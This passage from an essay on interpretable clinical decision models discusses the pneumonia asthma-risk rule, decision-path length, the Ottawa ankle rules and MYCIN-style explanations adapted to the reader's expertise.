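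Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. In the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled that the team asked the project's doctors about a rule linking asthma to lower risk in pneumonia patients. The doctors answered that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care, and these patients may also have sought help sooner because they watch their breathing. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If they had been sent home because a model labelled them "low risk", they would have lost the care that had kept their risk low.

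All the patients in the project's main database had been in hospital, so the project had to assume that anyone with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) stated this assumption in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, but it was false for patients with asthma.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of "low risk" patients to die. One rule set met that target on 4,352 test patients. It labelled 1,521 of them low risk, and 15 of those died. But the test patients had also received hospital care, so a patient whom intensive care had saved would have counted as a correct "low risk" prediction. Testing the model on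 more patients from the same database could not have exposed this problem.

The asthma rule was therefore accurate but dangerous. Caruana points out that an insurance company could reasonably use it to forecast costs, because the company would be predicting outcomes under usual care. Spotting the error required knowing how the hospital planned to use the prediction, and that information is in neither the rule nor the patient's chart.

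### Why a long path could hide the same mistake

With only one condition, the rule left no doubt about what was lowering the risk. Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question it. Now suppose that a tree had learned the same pattern, and that a pneumonia patient's path to "low risk" looked like this (the path is invented):

- age not above 60;
- no cancer;
- blood urea nitrogen below 30;
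- respiratory rate below 30;
- history of asthma.

The first four findings are reassuring, so a doctor who has read them already expects "low risk" and could easily take the asthma for a harmless detail. The path alone doesn't show whether asthma lowers the predicted risk. To find out, she would have to check the neighbouring branch, which gives the prediction for the same patient without asthma. If that prediction is "high risk", the tree has made the dangerous mistake of counting asthma in the patient's favour. If it is also "low risk", the asthma condition makes no difference to this patient's class.

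Showing the sufficient reason would help here, because it would list asthma only if the predicted class could change without it. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to ask why asthma was listed.

A tree can also spread the asthma pattern across several branches, each covering a few patients, or pick it up through related features. The pneumonia database also recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a tree without the asthma feature could still have learned part of the pattern. Caruana warns that deleting the troublesome variables doesn't solve the problem.

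This argument is based on how decision trees work. Nobody gave the single-condition rule to one group of doctors and the long path to another. The asthma example is also subject to selection bias, because it is known only because someone noticed the rule. If a similar mistake had been the fifth condition of a long rule and nobody had spotted it, it would not have been reported. The case shows that a very short rule can expose an error, but it cannot be used to estimate how often longer rules conceal errors.

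The people who caught the problem were reviewing the model before use and had time to discuss a rule that applied to every patient with asthma, whereas a nurse at a bedside sees one patient's prediction and has to decide what to do next.

### A short rule in a large model

The asthma rule was short, but the project's rule-based models were long. Cooper and colleagues generated six of them in 1997, with between 90 and 427 rules each. The average model had 204 rules and 475 conditions, or a little over two conditions per rule. A reviewer of the average model would have had to find one bad rule among about 200. The 1995 and 1997 papers print other rules as examples, such as one that predicts survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above 47.5. Neither paper prints the asthma rule, so it is unclear how many rules the team had read before they found it.

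If some of the rules that fitted a patient predicted survival and others predicted death, the model added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the outcome with the larger total. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes how a later rule set from the same research group, with 35 rules on 22 variables, turned these totals into a probability. If the rules for one outcome had a total strength of 350 and those for the other 150, the first outcome got a probability of 350 / (350 + 150), or 70%.

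In a model like this, anyone can quickly judge the asthma rule but can't tell from it alone how many patients with asthma would be sent home because of it. An 85-year-old with asthma and very low blood pressure might also match several high-risk rules that outweigh it. To work out the rule's effect for one patient, a clinician would need all the matching rules and their strengths.

The readable rules also did not reveal some related patterns. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 9,847 of the project's patients and found that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana mentions heart disease as well. He suspects the same cause, since such patients are already under medical care and probably get faster and more aggressive treatment. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart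 disease, so the team did not know about these patterns, although he believes the neural network had learned them.

The team rejected the neural network because it might have learned harmful patterns they couldn't find, even though it was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct its treatment of asthma but couldn't list its other mistakes. They had been lucky to discover the asthma problem through a separate rule-based model, because the two models had not necessarily learned the same things.

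The new model complicates the case for short explanations. It adds up separate contributions from 46 features and ten pairs of features, and displays each contribution as a graph. With 56 graphs, it is far longer than any decision path in the experiments, yet the asthma mistake is as easy to see as in the one-condition rule, because asthma has its own graph, which slopes the wrong way. The error was visible in both models because each shows the effect of asthma separately, which a short rule can do but is not the only way to do.

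An effect that stands alone is also easier to correct. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma contribution to zero or having an expert redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. In a rule set, the developer can delete the rule. Deleting a condition from the middle of a tree is harder, because the developer must decide which of the two branches below it to keep, and the choice affects every patient who reaches that point.

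The graphs also showed a problem that a path would probably have hidden. The database recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant either that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a tree trained on these data tested "heart rate not above 124", a nurse would read the condition as referring to a measured pulse, but many of the past patients who met it might never have had their pulse recorded. She could check her own patient's value correctly and still misunderstand what the condition meant in the data.

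### The Ottawa ankle rules

Doctors in an emergency department often have to apply a rule from memory while the patient waits. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, help them decide whether someone with a twisted ankle needs an X-ray. According to Queen's University's teaching page *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, the rules use five findings: inability to bear weight, from the history, and bone tenderness in four specific places, from the examination.

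Any one of these findings is a reason to order an X-ray. Written as a decision path, "X-ray" can therefore follow from a single condition, while "no X-ray" requires all five to be absent. This makes forgetting dangerous in a particular way. A doctor who forgets one of the four places may send home a patient with a fracture there. In the invented ward tree, where every condition must hold for "high risk", forgetting one would cause a false alarm instead. If a doctor remembered each of the five items with an independent probability of 95%, she would have the complete rule in mind only 77% of the time. (The 95% is an illustration.)

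Doctors have managed the five items of the Ottawa ankle rules well in practice. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules* reports that physicians with varying experience used the rules in many different settings to reduce the number of ankle X-rays without missing more fractures. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because it concerns real patients and injuries. The trial shows that five conditions are manageable, but it did not compare the rules with a longer or shorter version, so it does not show that a rule with eight would have failed.

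Success of this kind also does not prove that doctors remembered the rules. NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research, describes how one university hospital introduced them. Before the change, the emergency department sent 83% of patients with ankle injuries for ankle X-rays. The researchers then gave the physicians a brief lecture, a handout and a pocket card, and put up two posters in the department, so a doctor who was unsure of the fourth tender spot could check a poster.

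A short rule was apparently not enough to change what doctors did. In *Uptake of Validated Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Holroyd, Wilson and colleagues followed four hospitals over two years. In the first phase, all the emergency physicians received the validated rules on paper, but X-ray use did not fall (the rates were 92% and 93%). Other studies of ankle injuries suggest reasons unrelated to how easy the rules are to read, such as fear of lawsuits and patients who expect an X-ray.

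Surveys can easily miss this gap between having a rule and acting on it. Over 90% of Canadian emergency physicians reportedly used the ankle rules, but Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* that no one knew much about what "use" meant. A physician might apply the rules only sometimes, combine them with other considerations, or rely on a faulty memory of them. In their survey, they therefore asked separately about consistent use, exclusive use and correct recall.

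Brehaut, Wigton and colleagues (2006), in *Does a Clinical Decision Rule Guide Physician Decision-Making?*, used written patient cases to examine whether the rules govern physicians' decisions, as many physicians say they do. Unlike direct questions, cases can test this. If two patients can both walk and have no bone tenderness, a doctor who orders an X-ray only for the one with a badly swollen ankle is relying on something outside the rules. The same method could show whether a nurse using a decision path with six conditions responds to all of them or only to the two she considers important. No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied this method to how clinicians use paths displayed on a screen.

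Findings about recall don't carry over directly to a decision path shown on a screen. Clinicians don't have to remember the conditions, but they can still misread one, skip it, or compare it with the wrong value. In *Rules or Weights?*, people who had learned from rules did better when the rules stayed in view. A doctor who could name only three of the ankle rules' five items might apply all five correctly from a pocket card.

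It is hard to learn about the effect of length by comparing rules already in use, because length also affects whether doctors work from memory. Doctors can memorise a rule with five items. Few would try to memorise the pneumonia severity index, which Cooper and colleagues describe as using 20 variables, so doctors need a form or a computer for it. If clinicians made more mistakes with the index than with a five-item rule, or the reverse, the cause could be the number of items or the difference between remembering and reading.

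### MYCIN and explanations one rule at a time

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on treating serious infections, gave short explanations of long chains of reasoning. Its developers wrote the rules by hand with help from medical experts, and the conclusion of one rule could be a condition of the next.

In the ward example, one rule might infer "signs of shock" from a lactate above 2.0 and a systolic pressure below 100, and a second might infer "high risk" from signs of shock and a respiratory rate above 24. If a nurse asks why the 71-year-old woman is at high risk and the system shows only the second rule, the nurse reads "signs of shock and a respiratory rate above 24". This explanation is correct and takes seconds to read, but it doesn't mention lactate, so nothing prompts the nurse to ask whether the lactate result of 3.1 belongs to another patient. To learn that lactate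 was used, the nurse would also have to ask why the system inferred signs of shock.

Wallis and Shortliffe (1982) write in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that MYCIN's explanations were usually based on a single rule. A user who wanted to understand the overall reasoning had to request all the rules involved. A command could combine several rules into one answer, but only if the user added a number for the level of detail, and Wallis and Shortliffe report that people seldom used this option.

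That remark is a warning for any display that shows a short list first and the rest on request. It is only brief and includes no counts, and a modern link is easier to use than a numerical code. Still, a nurse has no reason to click the link unless she doubts the prediction, and the swapped lactate does not give her a reason to doubt it.

Displaying every rule would not always have been enough for clinicians to check MYCIN's advice. For one dangerous bloodstream infection, MYCIN advised combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug. The rule led to the right choice but didn't explain that the two drugs work better together than separately. An expert would know this, but a novice could follow every condition and still see no harm in leaving one drug out.

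Wallis and Shortliffe also list four purposes of explanations: helping developers find errors while building a system, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them. Only the first involves finding mistakes, and it serves developers. An explanation that persuades a doctor to accept unexpected advice does so whether the advice is right or wrong, as later experiments with wrong predictions found.

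### Fitting the detail to the reader

To improve on MYCIN, Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusts the length of an explanation to the reader's knowledge. Users rate their expertise from 1 to 10. The developers give each concept in a chain a score for complexity and another for importance. The program then displays the concepts whose complexity lies between

*expertise* and *expertise* + 2,

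and raises the upper limit by another 2 if the user asks for more detail. It always includes the two ends of the chain, and it adds any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise.

In one example, a program explains how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. The full causal chain has seven steps, and the program shortens it by different amounts.

| User's setting | Complexity displayed | Steps | Concepts between the gland and the stones |
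|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise 3 | 3 to 5 | 2 | High blood calcium |
| Expertise 3, more detail | 3 to 7 | 4 | Bone breakdown, high blood calcium, calcium in the urine |
| Expertise 6 | 6 to 8 | 5 | Activity of bone-dissolving cells, bone breakdown, high blood calcium, calcium in the urine |

For a user with expertise 6, high blood calcium is too simple to qualify by complexity, but it is included because its importance score is 8. This user therefore gets a longer explanation than the less expert user, whereas the researchers who designed the wound-care app expected experts to prefer the shorter one. But under the same formula, a user with expertise 9 would again get only two steps, this time through cyclic AMP, a molecule that carries signals inside cells.

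The scheme shows that an explanation can be adapted to its reader by choosing which steps to include, not just how many. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a prototype rather than a trial, so whether the scheme helps clinicians is unknown. They also assigned the complexity and importance scores by hand, which would be a lot of work for a model with hundreds of conditions.

Shortening a chain also removes information about how reliable it is. Each step in the kidney-stone example has a certainty score, where 1 means certain, and two of the seven steps score only 0.6 and 0.5. The two-step version states only that one thing causes the next, so a reader can't tell that some of the original steps are weak.

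For a nurse checking a prediction, the scheme's most useful feature may be that it always shows both the starting data and the final prediction. If the ward system reasoned from lactate to signs of shock to high risk, she would see the lactate at every detail setting and could question the value of 3.1. MYCIN typically cited one rule, which did not ensure that the user would see the starting data. If the mistake were in a rule connecting the lactate to the prediction, she might have to ask for more detail to see it.
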